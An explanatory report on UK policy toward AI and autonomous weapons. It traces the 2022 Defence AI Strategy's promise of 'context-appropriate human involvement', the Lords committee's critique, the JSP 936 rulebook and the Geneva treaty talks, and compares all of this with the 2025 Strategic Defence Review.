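# UK defence policy on AI and autonomous weapons, from the 2022 Defence AI Strategy to the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

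## What did the UK promise in 2022 about AI in weapons?

On 15 June 2022 the Ministry of Defence (MOD), the UK government department that runs the armed forces, published two documents on artificial intelligence (AI). The Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a plan for adopting AI across the department, from the back office to the front line. The accompanying policy paper, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", contains the government's position on weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one.

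Both grew out of the previous year's review of foreign and defence policy, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), better known as the Integrated Review. In it, Boris Johnson's government combined security, defence, development and diplomacy in one plan and aimed for "a leading edge" in AI by 2030. In the companion paper on the armed forces that followed, the Defence Command Paper, the government warned that future conflicts might depend on the speed of each side's AI, and promised a defence AI strategy, an AI centre and an ethical framework.

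Campaigners thought this left open whether policy on autonomous weapons had changed, a question raised in the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The UK's Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021). General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, had told Sky News in November 2020 that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. In November 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *MoD sets out strategy to develop military AI with private sector* (2022), the defence minister Annabel Goldie would not rule out lethal autonomous weapons in a House of Lords debate, but said the UK would not deploy them without human oversight.

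The official definition of "fully autonomous" was so narrow that a government could forswear such machines and give up almost nothing. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, Watts wrote that MOD doctrine of 2017 had reserved the term for machines able to understand "higher-level intent" and choose a course of action without human oversight. Watts called that a very high and possibly unattainable bar.

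### The Defence AI Strategy

The vision in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is to become, in AI, the world's "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation for its size. Four objectives follow:

- make the department "AI ready", with the necessary skills, data and computing power;
- adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage;
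- strengthen the British companies and universities that supply it;
- shape AI's development worldwide to promote security, stability and democratic values.

The ministry distinguished between "AI Now", mature tools for jobs such as logistics and intelligence analysis, and "AI Next", research that might give the forces new ways to fight. More than 200 research and development programmes were already running. Most of the 72-page document concerns recruitment, data and procurement. Computer Weekly found only one explicit mention of lethal autonomous weapons in it.

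In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it wanted "AI-enabled weapon systems". It expected new technology to shorten decision times and often to require responses "at machine speed", a theme the Strategic Defence Review took up in 2025. The strategy also contains a five-step scale of autonomy, which runs from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", where a system makes independent decisions within goals that people have defined. The ministry did not rule out any step on the scale. It acknowledged that reduced human involvement in operations could "create spirals of violence and escalation", and it promised human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in strategic systems. The strategy makes no equally firm promise about conventional weapons.

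### Two forms of human control

On the day the strategy launched, a minister told Parliament that the accompanying policy paper set out a "robust controls framework" for all AI-enabled military capabilities (Hansard, *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, 2022). This overstated what the paper contained, which was thirteen pages of policy and principle. The detailed rulebook, JSP 936, came only in November 2024.

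In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence declines to rule out AI in weapons, but accepts that some ideas may prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly. Its one condition is that weapons that "identify, select and attack targets" must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A person could supervise the weapon in real time, or set its "operational parameters" beforehand, such as what it may attack, where and for how long, and then let it run. The ministry says only that involvement "could mean" either of these, so they are examples rather than a minimum, and it leaves the choice to case-by-case judgement.

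The ministry argued that insisting on live human supervision in every case could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint", and gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons. A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, about 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level. A ship that detects one 30 kilometres away has less than eighteen seconds to respond, and its own interceptors need part of that time to fly. If a sailor has to assess the threat and approve each shot, the ship may well be hit. The defensive system therefore has to detect and fire faster than a person can react, so the crew makes its decision earlier, when it switches the system on and sets its limits.

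Navies have long accepted this reasoning. Watts noted that the Phalanx gun on Royal Navy ships can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision once the crew puts it in automatic mode. POST, Parliament's research office, also noted that a single system may have several modes, each needing a different amount of human input. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the gun is autonomous without specifying the mode.

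But the ship is the easiest case, because the targets are missiles, few civilians are likely to be near, and the engagement ends in seconds. None of that holds for a drone that searches a road for lorries, and the ministry did not restrict control by preset limits to defensive weapons or to use at sea. Live supervision also has a poor record. Burt, in *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, submitted for the campaign group Drone Wars UK in April 2023, listed failures of automated air defences, including the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and two Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. Burt blamed speed, complexity and the demands on operators who had turned from active controllers into passive supervisors. People were nominally in command of these systems, so the cases are evidence that a person at the console may control very little. This supports the ministry's doubts about supervision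 but does not show that preset limits would do better.

The ministry also denied that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable". It reasoned that success in combat usually depends on speed and accuracy, and that a machine can supply a great deal of both without taking over the difficult judgements. A computer can sort a thousand images in the time an analyst needs for one, and the analyst can still decide what to do about the result. The ministry's default is therefore "human-machine teaming", in which people contribute judgement and responsibility and machines contribute fast analysis. It gave both ethical and practical reasons for this, the practical ones including easier integration with existing forces. The default allows exceptions, such as the ship.

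### What the UK disavowed

Annex C of the policy paper covers what diplomats at the United Nations call lethal autonomous weapon systems. The ministry said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement were "not acceptable". It added that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them".

How much this promise excludes depends almost entirely on the word "context-appropriate". A weapon counts as fully autonomous only if it lacks appropriate human involvement. Limits set in advance can count as appropriate involvement, and the MOD decides case by case when they do. Read strictly, the promise therefore excludes only weapons that the UK itself thinks have too little human involvement. It does not cover a munition that searches for targets on its own for an hour if the ministry considers the munition's limits adequate.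 The phrase "no intention" also describes a present plan, which a later government can change without breaking any rule.

Watts quoted the US Department of Defense's directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ship's automatic defence meets that definition, but it is not necessarily a *fully* autonomous weapon under the British one.

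The ministry used stronger wording elsewhere in the annex. It opposed systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate" human involvement "throughout their lifecycle", and wrote that such weapons could not satisfy the law of war. "Meaningful" echoes "meaningful human control", the standard that many states and campaigners prefer, and implies that a token human role is not enough. The ministry did not explain how to measure whether human involvement is meaningful.

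In international talks, the UK wanted to avoid a long argument over definitions, because the ministry expected agreement on full or partial autonomy to be hard to reach and feared that technology would overtake whatever states agreed. It preferred to build norms of use and positive obligations, and to identify characteristics that would make it impossible for any system to comply with the law. It wanted to do this through the group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. It did not propose a new treaty on autonomous weapons; Goldie had told the Lords in 2021 that the UK was "unconvinced" by calls for one.

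### The law and the five principles

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to a weapon whether or not it contains AI. The ministry named four core principles. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and to aim only at lawful targets. Necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids causing suffering that the purpose does not require. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

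Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state carries out this review itself, before the weapon enters service. A favourable result clears the weapon but not every attack made with it, so the commander must still apply the four principles to each attack. If the weapon picks its target after launch, the commander has to apply them before launch, to targets that nobody has yet seen.

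On top of the law the ministry placed five ethical principles for all its uses of AI, in Annex A. They took eighteen months and consultation with more than 100 people and organisations, critics of defence among them, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022); the centre was the government body that helped to draft them. In brief:

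- Human-centricity: weigh a system's effects on people, good and bad, across its whole life.
- Responsibility: establish which humans answer for a system and how they control it.
- Understanding: make sure that the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: act in advance against unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: show that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

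The principle of responsibility applies most directly to weapons. The ministry allowed the level of control to vary, but called the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential". Someone must be responsible for the risk at each stage from development to retirement, including when the armed forces move a system to a new setting or combine parts from several suppliers. The strongest provision is that duty holders, who formally accept responsibility for a system, should refuse that responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. This gives a named individual grounds to refuse, which the phrase "context-appropriate" does not. The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel helped with the principles but, according to the paper, had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

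### A drone, a box and a time limit

Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to attack mobile rocket launchers inside an area five kilometres square for the next forty minutes. The enemy is jamming radio, so nobody can watch or recall the drone. Its software compares camera images with a stored profile of the launcher and attacks when the match is close enough. Because the drone identifies, selects and attacks targets itself, the 2022 condition applies, and only limits set before launch can meet it.

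| Feature | Result under the 2022 text |
|---|---|
| The officer knows the software's error rate, has recent pictures of the box and sees little civilian traffic | Satisfies it, through operational parameters |
| The drone can leave the box or continue after forty minutes | Fails: the limits no longer limit anything |
| No duty holder has accepted the risk | Fails the Responsibility principle |
| The drone revises its target profile in flight | Doubtful: the ministry allows for systems that learn, but someone must still control and answer for the outcome |
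| The box covers a town and the limit is six hours | Open: the paper has no maximum area or time, so the law and the ministry's judgement decide |
| The profile describes armed people instead of launchers | Open: the paper has no separate rule on targeting people |

The town matters because more traffic means more false matches. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian lorry in every thousand for a launcher. If forty lorries pass through the box, the expected number of false matches is 40 × 0.001, or 0.04 per mission, which is about one every twenty-five missions. If 3,000 lorries pass through the town in six hours, the expected number is three per mission. The drone, its software and the form of human involvement are the same in both cases. The second attack would very probably break the rules on distinction or proportionality, but an officer would not learn that from the policy paper's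 test for human involvement.

### First reactions

In *Our response to the UK's Defence AI strategy*, Van der Lem (2022), head of defence at Faculty, a company that sells AI to the defence sector, praised the "scale and seriousness" of the MOD's commitment to responsible AI. A week later, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues published a more informative response, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. They research extreme risks and AI governance, and had commented on drafts of the strategy. They welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk and new testing methods, but doubted that existing safety regimes could cope with modern AI. They also saw a tension between thorough assurance and the constant talk of "pace", and asked the ministry to set some red lines in advance.

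Drone Wars UK was much harsher. Its *Fine words, Few assurances*, published in December 2022, called the ministry's handling of AI's hazards "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment". Burt later cited the ministry's stated wish to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI as evidence that it put capability ahead of safeguards. Burt also criticised the plan to reduce AI risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", arguing that this usual standard for safety-critical equipment was too weak for such a new technology. The strategy itself supports the complaint about priorities, since it describes the ministry's "immediate challenge" as ensuring that ethical issues and questions of trust do not impede its legitimate development of AI.

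The most precise criticism appeared on launch day in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* (Moyes, 2022), a statement written for UK members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Article 36, a disarmament group named after the treaty provision, published it. Moyes co-founded the group and was also a member of the ministry's ethics panel. Moyes welcomed the recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable, and the end of the 2017 definition, which had directed concern at science fiction and away from weapons close to production. But Moyes wrote that "context appropriate human involvement" "could mean almost anything". The statement lists what the policy lacked: control over how long and over what area a weapon operates, understanding of the target profiles that trigger it, and any position on machines that fire on people. "Almost anything" is an overstatement, since the law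 and the Responsibility principle do exclude some weapons, but the criticism is correct on area, duration and human targets, as the example of the drone over the town shows.

The argument reached Parliament in September, at a hearing recorded in Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022). Verity Coyle of Amnesty International criticised the strategy for not supporting a treaty. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher who sat on the ethics panel but spoke in a personal capacity, called lethal autonomous weapons morally impermissible. Her team had found twelve different official definitions of an autonomous weapon, and she urged policymakers to agree on a definition before deciding what to permit. In Annex C, the ministry had instead put norms of use first and left definitions for later.

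## How was that promise turned into rules, and who checks them?

Watts and Burt had written their evidence for the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems, which considered the question of definitions postponed in Annex C. In its report of 1 December 2023, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee concluded that without an operational definition of autonomous weapons, the UK could not easily make meaningful policy on them or take a full part in international talks. Other states and organisations had adopted flexible definitions that did not depend on any particular technology, and the committee saw "no good reason" why the UK could not do the same.

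The committee also found context-appropriate human control hard to define. The minimum level of human involvement would depend on how complex and transparent the system was, how well its operator was trained, and when, where and for how long it ran. The committee asked for human control at every stage of a system's life, above all when the system selects and attacks targets, but did not propose a minimum level.

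The UK Government, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), answered each recommendation the following February. These are the ones that bear most on weapons and scrutiny:

| The committee asked the government to | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Adopt definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Build meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys | Agreed, and described this as existing policy |
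| Train operators well enough to override the weapon | Agreed, but said operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Show that Article 36 reviews work for weapons that keep learning, with thresholds for a new review | Said a new review "would be appropriate" after a material change, and set no threshold |
| Lead a swift international agreement that prohibits non-compliant weapons | Said existing law was effective and the UN expert group was the right forum |
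| Seek a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Repeated the promise of human political control, without taking up the ban |
| Publish annual spending on AI in defence | Saw the benefit, but said AI costs were hard to separate from wider programmes |
| Publish the ethics panel's papers and extend its work to autonomous weapons | Promised to publish minutes and membership, and said weapons were already within its remit |
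| Explain how it would apply its five ethical principles | Agreed, and promised a rulebook "shortly" |

The government explained human involvement more fully than the ministry had in 2022. It said people are involved at the many points where "authorised, suitably qualified and experienced people exercise judgement" to influence, direct or limit a system. Some of them work on policy, testing or training, long before an officer launches a weapon. The government also acknowledged that a fight at sea, or a fast air-defence system, might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment".

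A drawback of this broad account is that practically every weapon has some human involvement if a software tester's judgement counts. The important question is therefore how much of that involvement must come close to the attack, which the government left to context.

### Would a definition help?

The committee proposed calling a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". Partially autonomous weapons would make decisions in those functions to varying degrees.

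The government's main objection was political. It saw a strong tendency in the debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, and it called this a threat to British defence interests at a time when Russia was at war in Ukraine. It expected adversaries to use such a treaty to constrain the UK while ignoring it themselves. Its technical objection was that the committee's wording concerned what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls on it, and so might cover a system that its users had prevented from acting autonomously at all.

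The technical objection is fair. Because the committee wrote "can", the Phalanx gun would arguably count as fully autonomous even while its crew kept it in manual mode. But better drafting would fix this, for instance by defining a mode of use instead of a machine. The political objection is weaker, because a definition does not prohibit anything by itself. The United States has had one since 2012 without accepting a ban, although it can resist diplomatic pressure more easily than the UK can.

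In November 2024 the ministry gave its staff its own description of an autonomous system in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the rulebook known as JSP 936. An autonomous system is one that can act on high-level goals and choose between courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", even if people are supervising it. This description is also based on what the system can do, a feature the government had criticised nine months earlier. It shows that the ministry can describe autonomy when it needs to, though it would not serve as a treaty definition because it covers every kind of autonomous system, armed or not, and carries no presumption against any of them.

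The ministry's refusal to adopt the committee's definition mostly hurts Parliament. The ministry says it has no fully autonomous weapons, but a peer can't test that claim without knowing which weapons the ministry assessed and what limits it thought sufficient. Under the committee's definition, the ministry could list the weapons that qualified and defend each one.

### What JSP 936 requires

A Joint Service Publication is a standing rulebook for the whole of defence. In this one, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice. The rules cover AI that identifies objects in surveillance images, controls autonomous vehicles, suggests courses of action to commanders or helps with personnel work. They do not cover search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools. They apply from when a team first considers using AI and, as far as possible, to older systems.

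For a team developing a weapon, the main compulsory steps are these:

1. Identify the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer and take legal advice at the start.
2. Identify everyone the system may affect, including civilians and the targets of attack, and assess the effects in every mode and at every level of autonomy.
3. Define the conditions in which the system will operate, and put measures in place to bound its behaviour. The bounds may concern place, time or function.
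4. Set out, for each agreed use, where people exercise context-appropriate involvement and who is accountable. If the use changes, examine both again.
5. Rate the ethical risk by likelihood and impact, and get approval at the corresponding level.
6. Reassess the risk whenever a material change alters it, and withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

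The approval levels are:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

The level of approval depends on the *residual* risk, which is what remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the Army rated the drone from the earlier example as severe with no limits, but as moderate with a five-kilometre box and a forty-minute timer. The Army could then approve the drone itself. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards therefore also lowers the level at which anyone else examines them. The ministry lists AI "in kinetic effects", which includes weapons, for special attention, and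 teams must refer such projects to its AI policy unit where the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. That wording does not require every AI weapon to go to a minister.

The ministry also tightened the 2022 language on control. The policy paper called for human involvement that was "meaningful" and "context-appropriate". JSP 936 requires that people always be involved, throughout the system's life, in a way that "achieves meaningful human control" over its operation and effects. A team can no longer satisfy the policy by pointing to a person whose presence makes no difference. The requirement to bound a system's behaviour also partly addresses Moyes's complaint about area and duration, although the ministry set no maximum for either and no measure of when control is meaningful.

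Much else depends on judgement. The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It thought it "much more likely" that a given concept could be made to comply than that it could not. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it after assessing the extra risk. They may also trade ethical risks against military effectiveness if the responsible officer ensures that someone manages the result. The ministry conceded that people may be unable to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and relied on testing to establish the system's overall performance. The cover note described the rules as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many supporting tools were unfinished.

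### The officers who answer for compliance

By October 2025 seventeen organisations had nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. They include the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force, the nuclear weapons establishment and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Each organisation has to send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check.

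The Ministry of Defence described these officers' role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical" in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), its first public summary of their statements. They make sure that their organisations have procedures, training and a route for passing serious concerns upwards, but they do not test or certify systems. Project teams manage most risks locally. The officers also belong to the organisations whose conduct they vouch for. JSP 936 recommends but does not require independent ethics assurance on large or risky projects.

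The ministry called its implementation of responsible AI "formative" and named the shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge in all the statements. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Turning the policy into instructions for particular uses was "an ongoing task", which matters a good deal because the standard depends on context. The Army warned that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic".

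The summary does little to show whether the rules restrain weapons. The ministry did not say how many AI projects it had, how many it had rated severe, or whether an officer had ever stopped or changed a system. At the end, it promised to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them. The statements may well contain such details, but the ministry chose to publish only an overview.

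### The ethics panel

Outside challenge was supposed to come from the AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020) allowed the panel to scrutinise "the full span" of policy on ethical AI but gave it no power to make decisions, and the department's top civil servant was to chair it. The government relied on that wide remit in 2024 when it told the Lords that autonomous weapons were already within the panel's scope. But the ministry had not involved the panel in its 2022 policy on those weapons, so the remit did not guarantee that anyone would ask for the panel's advice.

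The panel also worked out of public view at first. In *Military AI* (2023), Drone Wars UK published papers it had obtained under freedom of information law. The ministry was then refusing to release the panel's minutes, although independent members had repeatedly pressed for openness. It has published the minutes since the Lords report.

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record the panel's eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025. The panel had last met in February, so it did not meet in the months around June, when the Strategic Defence Review was published. Officials told members that they were considering refreshing the 2022 approach to AI, given the review, the threats it described and the technical progress since ChatGPT. They presented this as a chance to "reaffirm" the ethical principles while strengthening the policy in areas such as resilience and clear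 governance.

The members, including Moyes and Taddeo, gave mixed advice. They said the new document should consider the ethical risks of *not* using AI and present ethics as a way to speed up progress. They also wanted more weight on ways for a person to disagree with the machine, because AI might leave people less able to influence the result. Members thought the review had missed an opportunity to say more about the ministry's part in shaping law and norms. They asked to meet more often, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule. The panel's future chair had not yet been confirmed.

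That schedule may have come to nothing. Drone Wars UK reported in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that the ministry had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", but did not give the group's members, remit or meeting dates. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence website still described the old panel in the present tense. The new name suggests a wider remit in which ethics may count for less, but it is weak evidence without published terms of reference.

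The 2022 wording still appears to be in force. JSP 936 made it binding on staff in 2024, and the ministry used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" again in October 2025. That December, officials described a plan to update the policy but did not suggest dropping human control. The ministry had committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026.

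### The talks in Geneva

Internationally, the UK has maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles to prevent autonomous weapons that by their nature could not be used lawfully, and that May it joined 51 other states in a statement on the human role. It also proposed an authoritative document on how the law applies, with agreed good practice. These measures would clarify or reinforce existing duties without committing the UK to a new treaty.

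In late 2023 the government joined the consensus that told the UN expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed turning them into a binding protocol, with twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

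The British government said little in public about that choice. In an exchange published as UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), an MP asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran answered for the Foreign Office on 20 October, four weeks before the conference that would decide on a treaty. She cited a UN resolution on military AI that the UK had co-sponsored, an international process on responsible use of the technology, and work with NATO. She spoke of "practical risk-reduction measures" but did not mention autonomous weapons or a treaty.

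The conference met from 16 to 20 November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They extended the experts' drafting work to 2028 and left the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). This outcome fits the position the government gave the Lords in 2024, but that does not show that British diplomats brought it about. It leaves the UK free to decide what human involvement is appropriate until at least 2028.

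## What did the 2025 Strategic Defence Review ask for, and how does it differ?

The British government was planning to buy far more uncrewed and autonomous systems while diplomats in Geneva argued about rules for autonomous weapons. Sir Keir Starmer launched the Strategic Defence Review (SDR) in July 2024, within two weeks of winning the general election. He appointed three people from outside the Ministry of Defence to carry it out: Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general; General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired Army commander; and Fiona Hill, a Russia specialist who had advised the White House. Their review came out on 2 June 2025, and the current online text, the Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), dates from 8 July.

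Six more people supported the three reviewers, including Sir Jeremy Quin, the minister who had launched the 2022 AI strategy. Quin also sat on the panel of MPs that questioned a minister about military AI in March 2024, according to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). At least one member of the team therefore knew the 2022 promise well, so its absence from the review is unlikely to be due to ignorance.

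The government accepted all 62 recommendations. That commits ministers politically, but it does not change the law or amend the ministry's rulebooks. Most of the spending also had to wait for a separate Defence Investment Plan, which the ministry promised for autumn 2025 and published in mid-2026. Starmer and the defence secretary, John Healey, made the government's promises in the review's forewords. The reviewers' advice, in the chapters, is often more cautious.

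### A force built around autonomy

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review described a shift towards autonomy and AI as "an immediate priority" for the conventional forces. It called for uncrewed and autonomous systems to be in service "in high numbers over the next five years", and expected them to bring greater accuracy and lethality at lower cost. It also said that regular troop numbers should fall no further and that the Army would still need armour and attack helicopters.

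The Strategic Defence Review sounds most at odds with the 2022 policy in its introduction, which says that networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous equipment now create military power, "with military systems making decisions at machine-speed". This describes modern war, and none of the review's 62 recommendations tells the ministry to hand decisions about attacks to machines. Later chapters use a milder term. Project ASGARD, an Army scheme for finding and striking targets at long range, is expected to provide "machine-speed decision support", and a Navy project and an RAF project are described in the same way. An officer who receives support still makes the decision, whereas an officer whose system makes the decision has to set its limits beforehand. The review does not say which arrangement it intends for weapons, although it does want the ministry to judge the new force each year partly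 by its "speed of decision-making".

The Strategic Defence Review says the Army will probably need a "20-40-40" mix. Crewed platforms such as armoured vehicles would make up 20% and control the rest: 40% reusable systems, such as drones that survive repeated missions, and 40% "consumables", such as shells, missiles and single-use attack drones. A UK government news story describes an Army trial on Salisbury Plain in which one operator in a crewed vehicle commanded a drone and two uncrewed ground vehicles. Their software detected and classified threats and passed the results to the operator.

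The Army could reach 20-40-40 without owning any weapon that chooses its own target, because an ordinary artillery shell is a consumable and a drone that a soldier flies by remote control is reusable. The reviewers also didn't say what the percentages measure. They can't be a count of items, because shells would far outnumber everything else. They aren't shares of spending either, because General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, wanted half of spending to go on the crewed 20%, as Fiorenza reported in *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation*.

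The best-known target is a tenfold rise in the Army's lethality, which the Review defined as "combat power (disruptive and destructive force)". It measured the rise against a conventional armoured brigade and tied it to "Recce-Strike", the Army's new way of combining sensors, AI and long-range weapons. The Review gave no date, but three days after publication the Ministry of Defence said "over the next ten years". Walker's milestones are to double lethality by 2027 and triple it by 2030, according to UK Land Power's *From a Vision to a Pathway* (2026). Even if the Army meets both, it will have to more than triple its lethality again by 2035 to reach the target.

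The other two services would also mix crewed and uncrewed equipment. The Navy would hunt submarines with frigates, uncrewed vessels and AI that detects their sound, and fly drones alongside piloted F-35s from its aircraft carriers. Janes, the defence publisher, found relatively little new in the maritime section. For the RAF, Healey promised "autonomous fighters". The review said only that investment in "autonomous collaborative platforms", uncrewed aircraft that fly with piloted ones, "should be considered" alongside the next fighter programme. It expected a crewed jet to remain at the centre of air combat until AI and autonomy reach "the necessary levels of capability and trust".

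### The money and the deadlines

On the day the review was published, the Ministry of Defence announced more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament (*Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*). Janes reported that more than £2 billion of this was new money.

The official texts describe the increase differently. The Ministry of Defence's two-page summary of June 2025, *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), promises "doubling investment in autonomous systems this Parliament". In his foreword to the July online text, Healey promises only to "invest in world-leading innovation in autonomous systems". The government seems to have kept the policy of doubling, however. Healey told MPs in *Strategic Defence Review oral statement* that the government would double the investment, and the later news story about the Salisbury Plain trial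 repeats the promise. The sums are also consistent with doubling, since £2 billion of the £4 billion total is new money. The summary and the foreword also differ on funding for the Digital Targeting Web, the planned link between sensors, decision-makers and weapons, which gets "up to £1bn" in the summary and "more than £1bn" in the foreword.

The reviewers also wanted at least 10% of the equipment budget to go on novel technology every year. Their main deadlines on autonomy were these:

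| By | Target |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | A first working version of a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre |
| April 2026 | Options for a "sandbox" at sea, where the Navy and industry can test new technology under more flexible regulation |
| July 2026 | A Digital Warfighter group of specialists in data, AI and drones, able to deploy beside other troops |
| 2027 | The Digital Targeting Web, after a minimum version in 2026 |
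| About 2030 | Uncrewed and autonomous systems in "high numbers" |

### Ethics, law and human control in the text

Almost none of the vocabulary of 2022 remains in the Strategic Defence Review. On each of the subjects that mattered most to the earlier policy, it contains the following:

- Ethics: one mention, and it concerns other countries. The reviewers warned that technology was outpacing regulation and that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". They did not state what standards Britain would keep.
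- Law: nothing on international humanitarian law or on Article 36 reviews of new weapons. The legal duties they mentioned include soldiers' healthcare and the obligations of reservists.
- Accountability: many mentions, nearly all about delivering programmes on time. Digital leaders, for example, should answer for building the Digital Targeting Web.
- Human control: nothing on conventional weapons. Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, "ensuring that political control is maintained at all times".
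- Harm to civilians: a remark that laser and similar weapons might "reduce collateral damage", another on the side effects of electronic warfare, and a reference to Russia's conduct.

The Review does not mention the Defence AI Strategy either, though it cites the government's civilian plan for AI. It asks the ministry to rewrite JSP 822, its rulebook on training, on the grounds that the rulebook made trainers too cautious. It does not mention JSP 936, which was then seven months old.

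### A changed rule or a changed emphasis?

| | 2022 documents | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Spread AI through defence and set an ethical policy for it | Prepare the forces for war against a state such as Russia |
| View of autonomy | A scale with five steps; more autonomy does not necessarily mean more capability | A source of accuracy, lethality and affordable numbers |
| Human role | Context-appropriate involvement in every weapon that selects and attacks targets | Crewed platforms control uncrewed ones; no standard for weapons |
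| Speed | Combat will often require responses at machine speed | Machine-speed decisions are already part of war, and faster decisions are a measure of success |
| Safeguards | Five principles, legal review, named people responsible | Political control of nuclear weapons; nothing specific to AI in other weapons |
| Targets | Broad aims, such as becoming "AI ready" | Numbers and deadlines |

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review did not change the rules. JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff whether or not a review mentions it, and none of the 62 recommendations requires a weapon that the 2022 policy would forbid. Even "making decisions at machine-speed" is compatible with that policy if people set the limits first.

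The Strategic Defence Review's silence on policy for AI in weapons is also largely due to the type of document it is. Its job was to decide what forces Britain needed and could afford, and nobody would expect it to reproduce an ethics policy. The 2021 Defence Command Paper, a fairer comparison, did promise an ethical framework for AI, but when none yet existed. By 2025 the ministry had its principles and its rulebook, so the review could reasonably treat the matter as settled. Still, it gave a full page to nuclear policy that it described as unchanged, and it could have done the same for AI in weapons in one sentence.

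The 2025 Strategic Defence Review changed the emphasis in ways that could affect how people apply the old rules. It treated autonomy as a direct route to capability, a link that the ministry had questioned in 2022. It also asked the ministry to sign contracts for some commercial technology within three months and to cut the burden of defence standards on suppliers by at least half. A team that buys an armed drone on that timetable still has to take the steps that JSP 936 requires, but it will have less time to do so and its superiors will be measuring its speed.

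### Ukraine, and the slow start after 2022

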